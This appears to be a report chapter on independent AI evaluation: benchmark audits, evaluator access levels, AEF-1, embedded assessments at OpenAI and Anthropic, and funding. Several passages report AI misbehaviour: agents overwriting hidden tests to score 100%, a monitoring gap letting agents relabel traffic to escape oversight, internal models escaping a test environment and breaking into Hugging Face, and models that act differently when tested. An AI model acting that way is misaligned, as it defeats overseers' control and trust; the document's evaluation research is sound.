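The same item-by-item check can detect unannounced updates to a model that the public uses. The evaluator repeats a fixed set of private conversations every month and counts how many verdicts change. The set should contain conversations that received the same verdict in several earlier runs, since those verdicts should rarely change by chance.

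For most published results, full logs and item scores would be enough to catch simple errors. When a regulator or buyer relies on a result from a restricted model, a supervised rerun of a random sample is a reasonable minimum. A second evaluator with its own software is worth the cost when a mistake could lead to the release of a dangerous model, because the other two methods can repeat a flaw in the original test.

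## What outside experts find when they check evaluations

A team that reruns the tutor's test with the original conversations and rubric will inherit any mistakes in them. Suppose the grader's note for one problem gives 2/5 as the sum of 1/2 and 1/3. A chatbot that steers the pupil towards the correct answer, 5/6, will lose marks in every run. Because the results will be consistent, someone has to check the test itself to find the mistake.

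### Five ways to check a test

| Check | Material it needs | A fault it might find in the tutor's test |
|---|---|---|
| Experts review the items | Items and reference answers | A note gives the wrong answer to a problem |
| Programmers inspect the grader and code | Rubric, grader instructions, code and a machine to run it on | An empty reply earns credit for withholding the solution |
| Readers go through transcripts | Raw outputs | The scripted pupil thanks the chatbot for help it never gave |
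| Analysts rework the scores | Scores for each item from several systems | Weak chatbots pass a conversation that strong ones fail |
| Critics dispute the claim | The stated construct, and scores on other tests | The score follows the chatbot's arithmetic, not its teaching |

Reanalyzing the scores requires the least disclosure, since a table of each model's score on each question is enough. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes one for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in dozens of subjects. The table covers 19 AI models and 1,792 questions. If the weakest models get a question right and the strongest get it wrong, the official answer may be incorrect. But only 39% of the table is filled in, so two models' totals may be based on different questions.

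### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse checked the official answers to the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and its own AI research agent, Crow (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The audit also advertised Crow, so FutureHouse had some interest in a striking result.

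Hurried reviewing is one likely cause of the wrong answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the test's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The organizers probably made the problem worse by keeping only questions that leading models failed.

Suppose a test keeps a question only if models' answers don't match the question writer's. Suppose also that writers supply a wrong answer 5% of the time, and that models can solve 80% of the sound questions. Of 1,000 submissions, 50 are faulty, and nearly all of those are kept because a model rarely gives the same wrong answer as the writer. Only 190 of the 950 sound questions are kept, so faulty questions make up about 50 of 240, or 21%. If models could solve 95% of the sound questions, the faulty share would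 be just over half. Any test that selects questions models fail will concentrate its own errors, and the problem grows as models improve.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded in a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, the paper that introduced the test. They describe a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting faults, and audits of samples of the questions. They estimate expert disagreement with the official answers at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one expert's disagreement is enough to count against a question.

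The gap between 18% and 25% comes entirely from the counting rule. If three reviewers each mistakenly object to 5% of sound questions, about 14% of sound questions will receive at least one objection, but fewer than 1% will receive two or more. However, a majority rule can miss a real mistake that only one specialist spotted. FutureHouse's 30% and the organizers' 18% therefore conflict less than they seem to, particularly as the two sets of questions also differed.

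In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Experts judged each question and its answer separately, using AI models' attempts and the official worked solution as further evidence. The team left 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The revisions include repairs to wording and to worked solutions, and "uncertain" means only that the team could not settle the matter, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of the answers were wrong.

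Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised test. On items whose question or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If those items produced the whole gain, they made up very roughly a quarter of the test, which is in line with the other audits. However, the team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and its method used AI answers to help find suspect questions. Wherever the experts deferred to the models, they moved the corrected answer towards the models' answers, which would raise scores by itself. Experts who hadn't seen the models' answers could review a sample of the revisions to show how often this happened.

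The audits have produced several versions of the test. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions, Zhai and colleagues released their own version, and Phan and colleagues planned an updated one called HLE-Rolling. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, 2026), which *Nature* published in January 2026, still described a test of 2,500 questions. A developer can now gain several points by choosing which version to report, so a score means little unless the developer names the version.

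### Tests that reward the wrong thing

A test with correct reference answers can still give wrong scores if its scoring software accepts other answers. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist for tests of AI agents and applied it to ten popular ones. The checklist distinguishes task validity, which means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, from outcome validity, which means it passes if and only if it completed the task. Seven of the ten tests had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The researchers then ran experiments to measure how much the flaws affected the results.

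| Test | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes every deliberately impossible request | A do-nothing agent gets 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the hidden tests | An agent can get 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The text matching is lenient, and nobody had validated the AI grader | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
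| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

τ-bench tests agents on customer requests, some of which should fail, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The software counts these tasks as successes if the booking records stay the same, so an agent that returned nothing beat one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

Evaluators can catch many such faults with little effort by testing fake systems before real ones. A system that does nothing should score close to zero, and one that submits the known solution should get full marks. The tutor's rubric would have failed the first test. A chatbot that never replies holds back the solution, so a grader applying the rubric literally would put all 200 conversations at level 1. If level 1 earned half credit, that chatbot would score 50% instead of close to zero.

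Zhu and colleagues also used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, the benchmark counted a SLEEP command in the database log as a success, but agents could put the command there without the attack working. This inflated scores by 32.5%. For another type, agents could reach a forbidden server directly instead of making the hacked application contact it. Preventing this lowered success rates by 10%.

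OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified mainly found the opposite fault, tests that reject good work. Three experts had already reviewed each of 1,699 problems to choose the 500 in the benchmark. For the 2026 audit, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. Another team checked every problem they flagged. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that were missing from the description. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described, and 5.1% had other faults.

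These percentages amount to 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 tasks are perfect. If the 82 are impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it cannot score above about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit, which left little room to measure progress. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes for the software it was repairing.

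An audit's error rate covers only the kinds of error that its sample can reveal. OpenAI picked tasks that a model had failed, so its audit was unlikely to find tests that accept incorrect work. Zhu and colleagues cite research that looked for such tests and found that agents had passed 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks with incorrect repairs. They add that insufficient tests made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

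OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI had created the Verified set, so this was not an outside audit, but its admission that its own test had failed is fairly credible. The replacement it recommends, SWE-bench Pro, needs an outside check more, because OpenAI's main evidence for it is that its own probes found less contamination.

### Whether the test supports the claim

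A test with correct answers and sound code can still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined the construct validity of benchmarks in 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. The researchers annotated the benchmarks in depth and used their findings to write a checklist for people who build new benchmarks. They warn that tasks only weakly linked to the abilities they are supposed to measure can mislead both research and policy.

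A review like this needs only the published papers, so it can cover hundreds of tests, but papers alone can't yield an error rate like the ones for Humanity's Last Exam. A paper may also define its construct carefully while the test's items measure something else. Reviewers often have little documentation to work from. In the *Evaluation Cards* database, the median benchmark has only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in.

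Comparing scores across tests provides more direct evidence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two ideas from psychology and applies them to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same trait give similar results, and discriminant validity means that tests of different traits do not. Suppose 20 tutoring chatbots take a test of how well they support pupils' reasoning. If their scores correlate at 0.9 with their scores on an arithmetic test but only 0.4 with their scores on another evaluator's tutoring test, the first test probably measures arithmetic. The chatbots compared should be of similar age, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, and this alone can make unrelated tests correlate.

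### A disputed government evaluation

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek. It compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. NIST announced that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates".

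Critics in online discussions called the report propaganda and objected that it compared freely downloadable models with the most expensive closed ones. That objection is only partly fair, because the American models included gpt-oss, which is also free to download. The objection to the framing is much stronger, because the Secretary's statement claims far more than CAISI did. MeriTalk reported that CAISI called its results preliminary, acknowledged methodological limitations, and wrote that including a model did not assert its superiority "on any specific task or in general". Adoption is also an odd item on the list, since it describes the market rather than the model.

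The test of political bias measures agreement with one government's talking points, so it can't show which model is less politically biased overall. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 matched misleading Chinese government talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. These figures may well be accurate, and a business choosing a chatbot has good reason to want them.

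CAISI's later work partly answers the criticism. When it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, CAISI expanded its set of political questions and warned readers not to compare the new scores with those in the DeepSeek report. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 has a place for the developer's own results next to CAISI's and includes confidence intervals and appendices on method. CAISI also publishes results that favour Chinese companies, such as its finding that DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than the most competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI still has a conflict of interest, because its stated duties include ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. Its measurements deserve more trust than the political statements about them, and would deserve still more if an institute from another country had repeated them.

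### From criticism to correction

Some procedures for correcting evaluations already exist. Epoch AI keeps a dated list of corrections to its mathematics test. Zhai and colleagues label each uncertain question with the reason for the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it, so that a suitable specialist can review it. A public list of this kind also saves critics from reporting the same fault twice.

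The bug bounty for Humanity's Last Exam gave people a reason to look for faults. Bounties work best for faults that one person can prove, such as a wrong answer. They work less well for the objection that a whole test measures the wrong thing, because the organizer would have to agree that its own project had failed before it paid the bounty. Review by a second evaluator can address that objection, but so far it happens case by case, as in the joint tests by government institutes.

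Companies can already publish objections to an evaluation, but Kalkar and colleagues propose a formal right of reply for companies assessed by licensed evaluators. For each serious problem, the evaluator would describe what it observed and what evidence would show the problem was fixed. The company could then fix the problem or give reasons for disputing the finding. After a fix, the evaluator would retest the system and check whether the fix had caused related faults. For example, an AI tutor that has learned not to praise wrong answers might also stop telling pupils when they are right.

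Technical disputes would go to a "skilled IVO panel" of one or more licensed evaluators that took no part in the original work. Kalkar and colleagues adapted the idea from Britain's financial regulator, which can order an independent expert review of a firm at the firm's expense. For AI, a protected reserve would pay for the panel, and neither the companies that fund the reserve nor the original evaluator could veto the review. Unresolved disputes would stay visible in the record. The panel, its reserve and the formal right of reply are still proposals. One weakness is that panel members would be judging other evaluators, who may compete with them for work or share their blind spots. Adding a specialist from outside the industry, such as a teacher for a dispute about the tutor, would help.

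A right of reply also corrects errors against companies more reliably than errors in their favour. Suppose an evaluator wrongly fails ten systems and wrongly passes ten others. The companies whose systems failed will complain, but the others have no reason to. If the panel corrects all ten wrongful fails, half the errors will remain, all of them favouring companies. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that the oversight body review some evaluations chosen at random and others that drew credible complaints. Those reviews matter most for wrongly favourable findings, and they would work better if teachers, parents and other affected people could also send disputes to the panel.

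### What the audits miss

Critics have interests of their own, as FutureHouse, Alibaba and OpenAI all did. Their findings are still worth considering because anyone with access to the questions can check whether an official answer is wrong. Error totals warrant more caution because they depend on what each critic chose to examine and how they counted.

The choice of tests is a bigger problem. Zhu and colleagues chose popular tests with public materials. Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified are among the best-known tests in the field. These audits also mostly cover tasks with a right answer. Zhai and colleagues revised questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle what is correct, and were cautious about subjects with weaker standards of proof. Error rates from such tests are weak evidence about a rubric for judging how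 a chatbot treats a distressed child.

Unpublished evaluations get almost no outside checks. For example, nobody outside CAISI can look for wrong answers in PortBench, its private software test. A test with few known errors may therefore be good, or outsiders may have been unable to check it. Even an audit that finds no errors can miss them if it covers only a few items.

Two reviewers working separately can estimate how many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose one finds 12 faulty conversations and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 12, so the second reviewer's 10 are probably about half of all the faults, which suggests about 20 in total. Together they found 16, which leaves about four undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers will tend to notice the obvious faults and overlook the subtle ones. An evaluator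 with a private test can have two outsiders do this in confidence, then publish how many items each checked, how many faults each found and how many both found.

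## Access, funding and control over publication

Outside reviewers can find mistakes in test items, code and scores, but only in the material the evaluator was able to collect. The company behind the tutoring chatbot controls much of that material. It decides who gets access, for how long and on what terms, and those decisions can change the evaluation's conclusion even if nobody alters a transcript.

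### Influence without touching the data

The company can start by choosing the evaluator. Suppose the tutor deserves 68%, the pass mark is 70%, and evaluators' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. An evaluator picked at random would pass the tutor about 25% of the time. If the company gets trial results from four evaluators and hires the most generous, the chance of a pass rises to about 69%, even if all four are honest. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) found that evaluations were voluntary and at companies' discretion, and that evaluators with no existing ties to a company had limited access. Companies can also choose when to be evaluated. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that developers may be readier to commission a one-off review when they expect a good result.

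Time limits make rare faults easier to miss. Suppose the tutor gives a harmful reply in 1 in 1,000 conversations, and the company lets the evaluator run 100 a day. The evaluator has a 39% chance of seeing the fault in 5 days and an 86% chance in 20. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the largest models. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Britain's AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

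The company may also control what the evaluator publishes. Redactions can remove the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place. Delaying publication can also keep evidence from readers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems evaluators find before they are published. This is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but if the report then describes only the repaired system, readers never learn that the company had missed the hole.

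A company that pays an evaluator has influence over the evaluator's income, and the prospect of future access or a job can sway even an unpaid evaluator. An evaluator who hopes to return next year may skip a test likely to embarrass the company, or pick the milder of two defensible wordings. Nobody could detect this by checking the data afterwards. A commenter on the forum post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* considers evaluators' fear of losing model access a much better criticism than their personal connections to AI companies. The commenter is right that connections alone prove little, but a person considering a job offer has much the same reason to be gentle as an organization that fears losing access.

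### Levels of access and the claims they support

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it wants to make. The first four rows below follow the January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, and the last follows the September paper on embedded assessments.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use the same service as customers | How the released product behaves, safeguards included |
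| Black-box, before release | Question an unreleased model, perhaps with safeguards off and its written reasoning visible | The model has a dangerous ability, or its safeguards fail against a known attack |
| Grey-box | Also read the probability of each next word and some internal signals, and retrain the model on chosen data | How likely a rare answer is, and what users could make of a modified model |
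| White-box | Also inspect and alter the model's internal calculations | The model is probably not hiding an ability |
| Embedded | Test the company's internal systems, question staff and read records | The company's safeguards work as it describes, and staff follow its rules |

The school authority needs only the access in the first row, because its pupils will use the public product. More access would cost more without giving the authority a better answer.

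A single success proves that a model can do something dangerous. Deeper access helps most with the much harder task of proving that it can't. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beginning its reply with a particular forbidden instruction. A black-box evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A grey-box evaluator can calculate the probability of those words directly, but still has to guess the wording, since the same instruction can begin in many ways.

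Black-box results are also less convincing when a model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could then look harmless in an evaluation and behave differently after release. It therefore wants outside evaluators to have white-box access so they can look inside the model for signs of hidden behaviour. Apollo would itself benefit from that access, but this doesn't invalidate its concern.

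Evaluators also need information about the training data, the configuration, the safeguards and the company's own tests. Companies sometimes provide very little. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An evaluator cannot check a statement like that, but could spot a weak method by reading full reports and transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of model access and information. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 when a model is far more capable than its predecessor or when the release decision depends on the result. They match the levels to the phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" in the EU code. The code does not define these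 phrases by access level, so a developer could read them differently.

Deeper access brings security risks. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and a list of working attacks would help criminals if it leaked. Developers can reduce these risks by running the evaluator's tests on their own servers instead of handing over a copy of the model.

Even with full access to a model, evaluators can't tell whether the company properly monitors the AI agents its own staff use. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat part of its monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could escape monitoring altogether by changing one setting to relabel its traffic. METR also found a fault that left some agents' calls to helper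 agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

In interviews, staff can describe habits and worries that no document records, and an evaluator can compare their accounts with the written policy and the logs. Interviews are weaker evidence when employees fear the consequences of speaking, and some employees may move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluator can't see.

### AEF-1 and its critics

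AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for access and independence, and evaluators can report how they met them by filling in its checklist. Its conditions include:

- **Access.** The evaluator must have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This ties access to the claim, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the standard does not say concretely when each kind of access is necessary.
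- **Control.** The developer must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The evaluator must clearly disclose any that are relevant. The checklist asks, for instance, whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

METR used the checklist in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered several developers. The Forum also lists Transluce's mental health evaluation as an early use. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, has published an account of how it meets the standard. It says it tests versions as close as possible to the release versions, with the same tools and settings. All three organizations belong to the Forum, so these examples show that the standard is usable, but they don't show that outsiders accept it.

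In November 2026, Bak-Coleman questioned whether the Forum's members are independent, because billionaires behind the charities that fund evaluators also invest in AI companies. He applied the test in METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict would trust the assessment materially less. People involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1 in response. He read it and published a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, on 3 December.

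The clearest fault Bak-Coleman found is that the checklist covers only people who work for the developer now. It misses someone who left last month, recently finished a consulting contract or has a job offer. The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives real examples of all three kinds of conflict, including an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's assessment of the company. METR disclosed those talks in its report, though the checklist did not require it. A less careful evaluator could have answered every question truthfully without mentioning them.

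AEF-1 forbids control by the company under test but does not expressly forbid control by a competitor, which could gain just as much from a harsh report. It does require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, became an assessor of OpenAI in November 2026. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had invested in Goodfire in 2025, though nothing public shows that it has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a rule for similar cases that lets a guideline panel member with ties to a competing drug maker join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

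Bak-Coleman also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 cannot address the promise of future access. A simple remedy for the donor problem is to ask major donors about their holdings and publish the answers. Future access is a harder problem, because readers would learn nothing new from disclosure. Every evaluator that wants to keep working has an interest in being invited back. A contract that guarantees several rounds of access regardless of the first round's findings would help more than disclosure.

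None of his examples shows that a conflict changed a finding, and banning everyone with past ties would exclude much of the small group of people who can do this work. But these are weak reasons to keep the checklist as written, because adding questions about the past four years, pending job offers and donors' shareholdings would take almost no effort and exclude nobody.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

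An embedded evaluator works inside the company, as METR's employee did at Anthropic. US nuclear regulators similarly keep at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk-assessment teams. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

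On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which has more than 100 signatories, set out five conditions for credible embedded evaluations. In November, Transluce published the terms of its six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so readers can compare them with the Forum's conditions.

| Condition | The open letter | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
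|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership by AI companies, no other significant business with them, no pay that depends on findings, full editorial control | No pay, though OpenAI covers computing and workspace; Transluce has editorial control, with two restrictions; OpenAI approves its staff |
| Range of views | Several expert organizations, free to report disagreements | One of four organizations at OpenAI |
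| Transparency | Public methods, findings and terms; brief, narrow redactions; direct contact with the board | OpenAI may request redaction of any non-public information; no published results on internal-only models; a board committee gets the full findings |
| Protection from retaliation | Safeguards against lawsuits and loss of funding | None among the published terms |
| Access | The same as senior staff who do comparable work | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |

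The most serious gap is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce finds that such a model deceives the staff who use it, the board committee will hear about it but the public won't, even though unreleased models are where outsiders most need an evaluator with inside access. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

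OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR as the other three assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for models that try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors. Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of OpenAI's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, but considers the partners credible and the work valuable. Both points seem fair, because the pilots give outsiders more than they had in August but clearly less than Altman offered in September.

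On the day of the open letter, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards from inside the company. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That is far more than a nonprofit could raise, and Accenture would still have income from other clients if Anthropic dropped it. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it may profit when customers trust the models it has tested. The letter's first condition rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the company they evaluate, and Accenture would have to show that it has none. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

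So far, the public has learned more from two earlier visits than from these commitments. METR included its findings from Anthropic in the *Frontier Risk Report* and said there that it had removed some context without marking each omission. On the other visit, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating an incident in which OpenAI's internal models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Transluce's access begins in early December, so its findings can't appear before January 2027.

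The OpenAI visit illustrates the point in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The investigators were on site but could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A reader who knew only that two respected organizations had investigated on site would have trusted the result too much. The published report is useful because it describes these limits.

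Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluation to become continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to a senior safety employee, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to the government. The company would also publish which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress.

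Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may become reluctant to criticize them. Charnock et al. suggest having the evaluators' off-site colleagues review the findings. Rotating evaluators would also help, though each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems. The case for continuous assessment rests on two short pilots and on comparisons with other industries. Two of the paper's eight authors also signed the open letter. If a company will grant either a continuous presence or publication rights, but not both, publication rights are more valuable, because an evaluator who visits for six days and publishes a full report tells the public more than a resident evaluator who can't publish.

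### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. The Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026) reported that OpenAI announced the dismissal of three safety researchers on 9 October for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

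According to the same report, the three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. One researcher reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company must be able to discipline staff who leak secrets, and talking to an evaluator doesn't make every disclosure acceptable. Either way, the dispute could make other employees more cautious. An engineer who knows of a weakness in a company's monitoring, but isn't sure whether the rules allow mentioning it to an outside evaluator, may decide to say nothing. A written rule would help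 more than general encouragement. It could allow employees to answer any question within the agreed scope of an assessment and bar the company from punishing them for their answers.

### Who pays

When the company pays for an evaluation, the business that creates the risk bears the cost and the evaluator can hire enough people, but the company can also choose a more lenient evaluator next time. Credit ratings are the standard example of this problem. Before 2008, banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, so they could shop for a rating they liked, as the tutor's maker did with its four evaluators. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 later lost it. Payment was only one cause, since the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall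 nationwide.

Philanthropic funding removes the direct payment from developers to evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls such funding unpredictable and too small to support a large evaluation industry. Philanthropy also leaves a conflict of interest when donors' wealth rises with the value of AI companies. Nor does a grant give evaluators access to models. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but it still needs OpenAI's permission to see each model.

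Governments can fund evaluators without relying on developers' goodwill, and they can pass laws that require access. But government evaluators depend on ministers, who can cut their budgets or change their priorities after an election. National interests can also complicate their work, as they already do in CAISI's tests of Chinese models.

The remaining option is a pooled fund. Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund and that their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, bring the founding members together. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better than its payments to Accenture. Pooling makes an evaluator less dependent on any one company, but a voluntary fund is fragile. If five companies contribute $20 million each and one leaves after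 a harsh report, the fund loses a fifth of its income, and the other four learn that they can pressure the evaluator by threatening to leave.

A compulsory levy removes the threat that a company will withdraw its funding. The United States has used one since 2002, when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after a series of accounting scandals. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and most of its money comes from a mandatory fee on those companies, set largely in proportion to their market value. No company can cut the board's income by withholding its share. However, companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the levy doesn't protect the auditors from financial pressure.

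An AI levy would therefore have to pay the evaluators themselves, and someone other than the developer would have to assign them. With random assignment, the tutor's maker would again have a 25% chance of an undeserved pass. A levy needs legislation, and whoever runs the fund becomes the new target for lobbying. A levy also doesn't guarantee access or remove evaluators' hope of a job at the company they assess. Cooling-off periods, which make evaluators wait before joining a company they have assessed, can reduce that last problem, but they also make evaluators harder to recruit.

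For legally required evaluations, a levy with assigned evaluators seems the best of these options, because it is the only one that prevents companies both from shopping around for a lenient evaluator and from threatening to withhold money. Philanthropy would still be useful for funding research that neither companies nor governments want.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

Some independent researchers test a public chatbot without asking the company that makes it. They don't need a contract or an invitation to return, so the company has less influence over what they examine. It can still close their accounts or sue them. If a researcher poses as a distressed twelve-year-old to see how a tutoring chatbot responds, an automatic filter can't distinguish this from misuse and might block the account after 20 of 200 planned conversations.

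A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for two kinds. A legal safe harbour protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one protects them from losing their accounts. Computer security offers a precedent. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends that organizations treat good-faith research under their published policy as authorized and commit not to sue over it. The US Justice Department also told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But the Justice Department's policy doesn't bind private companies, and testing whether an AI tutor is kind to children may not count as security research.

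Evaluators inside a company need similar protection in their contracts for their tests and the findings they report. The protection can lapse if they go beyond the agreed scope, which reasonably addresses the worry that a safe harbour excuses theft.

If researchers working without a company's invitation register their accounts to avoid suspension, the company learns which conversations are tests and could give those accounts a more careful version of its chatbot. A university could instead hold a list of the researchers' accounts and confirm that an account belongs to a researcher only after the company has blocked it. This arrangement would still depend on the company's consent, and only a law could stop the company from withdrawing it after an embarrassing result.

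## Who licenses and checks the evaluators

An evaluator can have full access, no ties to the company and complete control over its report, and still be bad at the job. The school authority that wants the tutoring chatbot evaluated could hardly tell. It can't judge the evaluator's grading software, and it will probably hire an evaluator only once, so it can't learn from experience. People who ride in lifts or rely on company accounts are in the same position, and they depend on a chain of organizations that check one another's competence. Most of that chain does not exist yet for AI.

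### From a written standard to a licence

A standard sets out what competent work requires, and an accreditation body checks that a testing or certifying organization meets it. A public authority can then designate the organization, which gives its findings some official standing. Kalkar and colleagues want each designation to cover a defined kind of work. In their example, an independent verification organization (IVO) designated to assess AI classroom tutors could not automatically assess hacking ability too. It could bring in specialists or join a consortium, provided that one lead organization stayed accountable.

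The people who run evaluations need their own certificates, because an organization can keep its license after its best statistician leaves. Someone also has to inspect a share of the organization's finished evaluations and be able to withdraw its license.

| Link | What it should establish about the tutor's evaluator | State for AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | What a sound evaluation requires | Guidance and voluntary standards such as AEF-1 |
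| Accreditation | The organization meets the standard | Exists for firms that certify companies' AI management, but not for evaluators as such |
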